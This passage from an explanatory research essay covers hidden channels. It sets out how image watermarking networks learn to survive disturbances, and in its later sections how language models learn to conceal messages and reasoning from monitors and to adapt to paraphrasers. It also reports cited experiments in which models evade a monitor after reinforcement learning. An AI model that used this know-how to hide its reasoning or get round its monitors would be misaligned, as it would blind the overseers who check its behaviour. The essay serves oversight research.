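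STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the data carry no trait, so someone has to check what the direction does. A skill that every data set teaches equally could look like a trait. The method also requires several data sets from the same teacher, and it assumes that the trait affects all of them similarly. Egan and colleagues have not tested it on traits that appear only after a trigger, such as the German answers to Michael.

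## Experiments in which the sender learns under the disturbance

Like the teacher in subliminal learning, the senders in most of the tests with planted messages could not adapt to a warden, because their codes were fixed before the disturbance began. Such a test can make a defence look more effective than it is, because it shows only that the disturbance destroys one particular code, which the sender had no reason to make robust.

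A sender that trains under the disturbance gets feedback about which signals survive. If a warden rounds every pixel, for example, a faint signal survives only in pixels whose values are near a rounding boundary. The receiver makes fewer errors when the sender uses those pixels, so training reinforces their use. After thousands of steps, the sender may use only those pixels, or change the values of others enough to cross a boundary.

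### Hiding messages in damaged images

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained networks in this way to hide a 30-bit message in a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. One network writes the message into the image, a disturbance damages the result, and a second network reads the message from what is left. A third network tries to tell altered images from originals. Training of the sender and receiver lowers the sum

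message error + 0.7 × image change + 0.001 × detection penalty

In HiDDeN, the message is meant to survive the disturbance, for example so that a photographer can prove ownership of a picture. The paper therefore shows what a sender can learn when training directly rewards survival, which is a stronger incentive than the street-map network had.

The disturbances included blurring, cropping to 3.5% of the image, and dropout, which keeps a random 30% of the altered pixels and restores the rest to their original values. Cropout is similar but keeps one square of the altered image and restores everything around it.

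JPEG compression was harder to include because it rounds the strengths of the waves that make up an image, and training can't trace errors back through rounding. Zhu and colleagues instead used two imitations of JPEG. One always deletes the same fine waves, and the other deletes waves at random but is more likely to delete finer ones.

When trained without disturbance, the receiver got 50% of the bits right after real JPEG compression at quality 50, the same as guessing. Training with simulated JPEG compression raised this to 85%. If the errors are independent, the capacity rose from zero to about 12 bits per image. A warden who had tested JPEG only on the network trained without disturbance would have concluded that it closed the channel.

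The sender achieved this robustness by changing the image more. The table shows the typical change per pixel, on a scale of 256 grey levels, calculated from the reported quality of the brightness channel.

| Disturbance in training | Image quality | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 dB | 1.5 levels |
| Cropout | 47.2 dB | 1.1 levels |
| Dropout | 42.5 dB | 1.9 levels |
| Blur | 40.6 dB | 2.4 levels |
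| Crop | 35.2 dB | 4.4 levels |
| Imitation JPEG, fixed | 30.1 dB | 8.0 levels |
| Imitation JPEG, random | 28.8 dB | 9.3 levels |
| All of them in turn | 33.6 dB | 5.4 levels |

Against JPEG, the sender learned to raise its signal's power about 28-fold or more. Some autoencoders also learn to enlarge their signals. Zhu and colleagues judged the altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals, so this sender could enlarge its signal without a visible change. A stricter limit on image change would have made this much harder.

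### Disturbances that the sender has not met

Some of the robustness learned in HiDDeN carried over from simulated JPEG to real JPEG, and to stronger versions of the disturbances used in training. The network trained on dropout still got at least 95% of the bits right when only 10% of the altered pixels survived, a third of the share that survived in training. Against most disturbances, a single network trained on all of them in turn was nearly as good as a network trained only on that disturbance. On cropout, for example, it scored 94%, compared with 97% for the network trained only on cropout.

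Zhu and colleagues compared only networks trained on the disturbance being tested, on all the disturbances, or on none. They did not test whether training against one disturbance, such as blur, helps against another, such as JPEG compression.

Later comparisons suggest that robustness to one kind of damage often fails to carry over to another. *MT-Mark* (2025) reports tests of LaWa, a hiding system trained without flips or affine distortions (which slant or stretch an image). LaWa was nearly perfect on the geometric changes it had trained with, but its bit accuracy was 88% on flipped images and 58% on affine ones. Another system, MBRS, was perfect on cropped images but at chance on flipped ones.

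*Meta-FC* (2026) describes a method that prepares networks for unfamiliar disturbances by repeatedly testing them on disturbances left out of the current round of training. The experiments trained five hiding systems on two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise and undamaged images, then tested them on eight other disturbances, including JPEG, cropping and changes of contrast. The method generalised better than standard training at equal image quality.

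### Image hiding in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems carry much longer messages with fainter changes. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, hid 256 bits in large images with a typical change of about one grey level. They then changed each image's brightness, cropped away half its area and applied JPEG compression. The receiver still got 91% of the bits right on AI-generated images and 94% on photographs, which corresponds to roughly 140 and 170 bits of information per image. These images had about 100 times as many pixels as HiDDeN's, so each pixel had to carry less.

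Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, measured the capacity left in three such systems. Multiplying their figures by the message lengths gives the number of bits per image:

| System | Undisturbed | JPEG | Doubled contrast | Cropping | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal, 256 bits | 246 | 225 | 184 | 192 | 202 |
| Video Seal, 256 bits | 218 | 192 | 120 | 54 | 192 |
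| TrustMark, 100 bits | 98 | 95 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

TrustMark scores zero after a 90-degree turn because its receiver never learned to turn the image back. The turn only rearranges the pixels, so the information is still in the image, and a receiver that reversed the turn could read the message.

These systems also use only part of their networks' capacity. Gesny and Giboulot trained a new system that has nearly the same network design as Pixel Seal but represents the message more efficiently. It reached up to 656 bits per image, and about 2.5 times Pixel Seal's capacity under both ordinary and geometric disturbances, with the typical change again held at about one grey level. The residual capacity measured on today's senders can therefore be well below what a better-trained sender would achieve.

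In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 hiding methods against 34 disturbances and found none that survived all of them. Many learned methods tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops but failed when the image was rotated by an odd angle. Regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the whole picture, did the most damage to messages added to a finished image.

Messages survived much better with some methods that embed them while a diffusion model generates the image. These methods choose the random noise from which the image develops, so the message affects the whole image. Regeneration replaces fine detail but is meant to preserve the content, so these messages survive it much as messages encoded in a text's meaning survive paraphrasing.

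### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning in text

A language model can adapt too, but how it can use a hidden channel matters as much as whether it can open one. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares two uses. In hidden messaging, the model is given values and conceals them in an ordinary-looking answer. In hidden reasoning, it must calculate the values itself, step by step, using the concealed values as working notes. Neither experiment used a paraphraser, but a monitoring model scored how suspicious the answers looked.

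Schulz and colleagues first gave eight leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, instructions and worked examples. Several could pass messages accurately without looking suspicious, but essentially none could reason this way. The first few hidden values were usually right, and the rest were guesses. The researchers think the models had worked out the first steps silently and then merely written them down.

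Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, learned to pass five yes-or-no values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it also had to calculate the values, its accuracy was still 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

Finally, they trained six models directly on correct examples. The hidden task was to keep a running total and record its remainder after division by three, nine times. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to get 95% of the values right. For models that never reached 95%, it shows the accuracy when training stopped, compared with 33% for guessing.

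| Model | Hidden messaging | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not after 10,000 (39%) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not after 21,000 (52%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not after 2,000 (36%) |

Lack of capacity can't explain the difference. Nine values with three possibilities each come to about 14 bits, and the same models could already conceal 14 bits in the same kind of answer. Reasoning in an unreadable form, without disguising it as innocent text, was also easy and took at most 200 steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, conceal it and write a sensible answer all at once, but they did not test this explanation.

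The one exception was a planning task whose answers contain many arbitrary choices. There, GPT-5.5 learned hidden reasoning from examples alone and got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% without any working, though the other eight models tested failed. The mid-sized Qwen model learned it within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers altered one hidden value partway through, the trained model carried the error forward, which suggests it was using its hidden reasoning.

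A low residual capacity therefore protects a warden much better against long hidden reasoning than against the leak of a single secret. Passing on a single secret is easy to learn and takes few bits. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate of 3 bits per kilobyte, a choice among five options takes less than one kilobyte of text. A hidden calculation that has to record one of five states at each of 100 steps would take about 77 kilobytes, and the model would also need a skill that most models in this study lacked.

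The exception makes this less reassuring, because arbitrary choices are part of an answer's content and a paraphraser that preserves content would probably leave them unchanged. Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents make many such choices in their ordinary work. They also applied their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, and in several comparisons only the more capable model succeeded.

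Agents can also adapt to a paraphraser. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that paraphrasing cut recovery between agents from 98.8% to 45%, but that agents whose messages were paraphrased from the start reached 75–87.5% by round 60.

### What makes adaptation harder

A sender can't exploit the exact behaviour of a disturbance that is drawn at random each time. It can learn where a fixed rounding rule has its boundaries, or which words a given paraphraser never changes, but not which pixels the next random draw will restore. It can still learn to repeat its message, as HiDDeN's dropout network evidently did, so randomness lowers the rate at which information gets through but rarely closes the channel.

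Drawing a different type of disturbance each time didn't stop the sender in HiDDeN from adapting either. It learned a code that withstood all the types, but this code changed the image more.

Disturbances that the sender has never trained against are often more effective, as the results for LaWa show. This advantage lasts only while the warden keeps them out of the sender's training, and it shrinks if that training covers a broad range of damage or if the new disturbance resembles one the sender has trained against. For example, two paraphrasers that both preserve the order of an argument would leave the same meaning codes in place.

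The timing of the disturbance involves a trade-off. A disturbance applied only after training acts on a hidden code that never had to withstand it, but by then the system may depend on that code and may perform worse at its legitimate task when the code stops working. A disturbance applied during training removes the reward for fragile codes, which can improve performance on the legitimate task, as it did in some of the street-scene experiments. But any hidden code that still develops will be able to survive the disturbance.

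The warden keeps more of the advantage if only the receiver can adapt after the disturbance begins. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, kept the sender fixed and continued training the receiver, with messages of 64 to 16,384 bits. The extra training did not remove the main limits on robustness, and training on compressed video made the receiver worse at reading the messages. These results apply to systems that assign each part of the message to its own block of the image. The receiver in such a system can't recover parts of the message that the sender placed where compression would destroy them.

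Reducing the reward for sending should also help, because less noise is needed to make agents give up extra bits that gain them little. Schulz and colleagues tested a weaker reward on the planning task, given only for the final answer instead of for every correct hidden value. The mid-sized Qwen model stayed at chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B still reached 100% by step 30, so a sparse reward may hold back only weaker models.

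Penalties on visible changes can prevent a code from forming if they apply from the start of training. When Souček and colleagues kept the signal as faint as in the finished system from the first step, the networks learned nothing and the receiver's accuracy stayed at 50%. The same happened when the network that looks for visible traces was active from the start. Pixel Seal works because training starts with a strong, obvious signal and makes it fainter later. A warden should therefore apply such limits from the start, since a code that has already formed can survive gradual tightening.

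### The dispute over paraphrasing during training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, has proposed adding a paraphraser to the training of reasoning models. One model would write the reasoning, a paraphraser would reword it, and a second model, the "face", would write the answer from the reworded text. Training would not punish the reasoning model for alarming thoughts, in the hope that it would keep writing them openly.

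The argument for the paraphraser is that it would remove any code in the wording before the second model read the text, so the code would never earn a reward. Experiments on image networks support part of this argument. Noise in the training loop reduced the networks' reliance on faint signals, though it did not always remove the signals. The claim seems untested for reasoning models trained at full scale.

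Supporters can also argue that no amount of training will get more information through a paraphraser than its capacity allows. But Roger and Greenblatt's figure of at most 3 bits per kilobyte covers only the codes they tried, and a sender trained against the paraphraser might find a better one.

The main objection to training with a paraphraser is that it selects for codes that survive paraphrasing. Researchers have tested this in smaller settings. Besides their own result, Dineen and colleagues cite Mathew and colleagues (2025), who found that hidden messages survived paraphrasing after optimisation against it. Neither result shows how often a reasoning model would develop such a code when trained only to solve problems.

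A robust code would also be harder to find afterwards, because a paraphrase-and-distil test with a similar paraphraser would probably reveal nothing.

Another objection is that a faithful paraphrase can't expose a harmful plan that the model has omitted or described in innocent terms. A model can write this way if training punishes it for revealing such plans. Kokotajlo's proposal tries to avoid this by not applying that penalty to the reasoning.

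abramdemski, in *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, doubts that this would help much in practice, because large AI companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results. With very low confidence, he would rather discourage companies from leaving the reasoning free of safety training than encourage it. This is a prediction about companies' behaviour, and no experiment on paraphrasing could settle it.

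Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, considers arguments for and against paraphrasing during training, along with two compromises: paraphrasing only after training, or switching to a different paraphraser after training. The second would keep the training benefit while exposing the model to a disturbance it had not adapted to. If performance fell after the switch, the model might have been relying on patterns specific to the first paraphraser, or it might just be unused to the new style.

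The main objection is more worrying if training pushes a model hard towards a hidden code. Schulz describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which a model could evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning aimed at evasion. Schulz considers comparing that pressure with the pressure in ordinary training an open problem.
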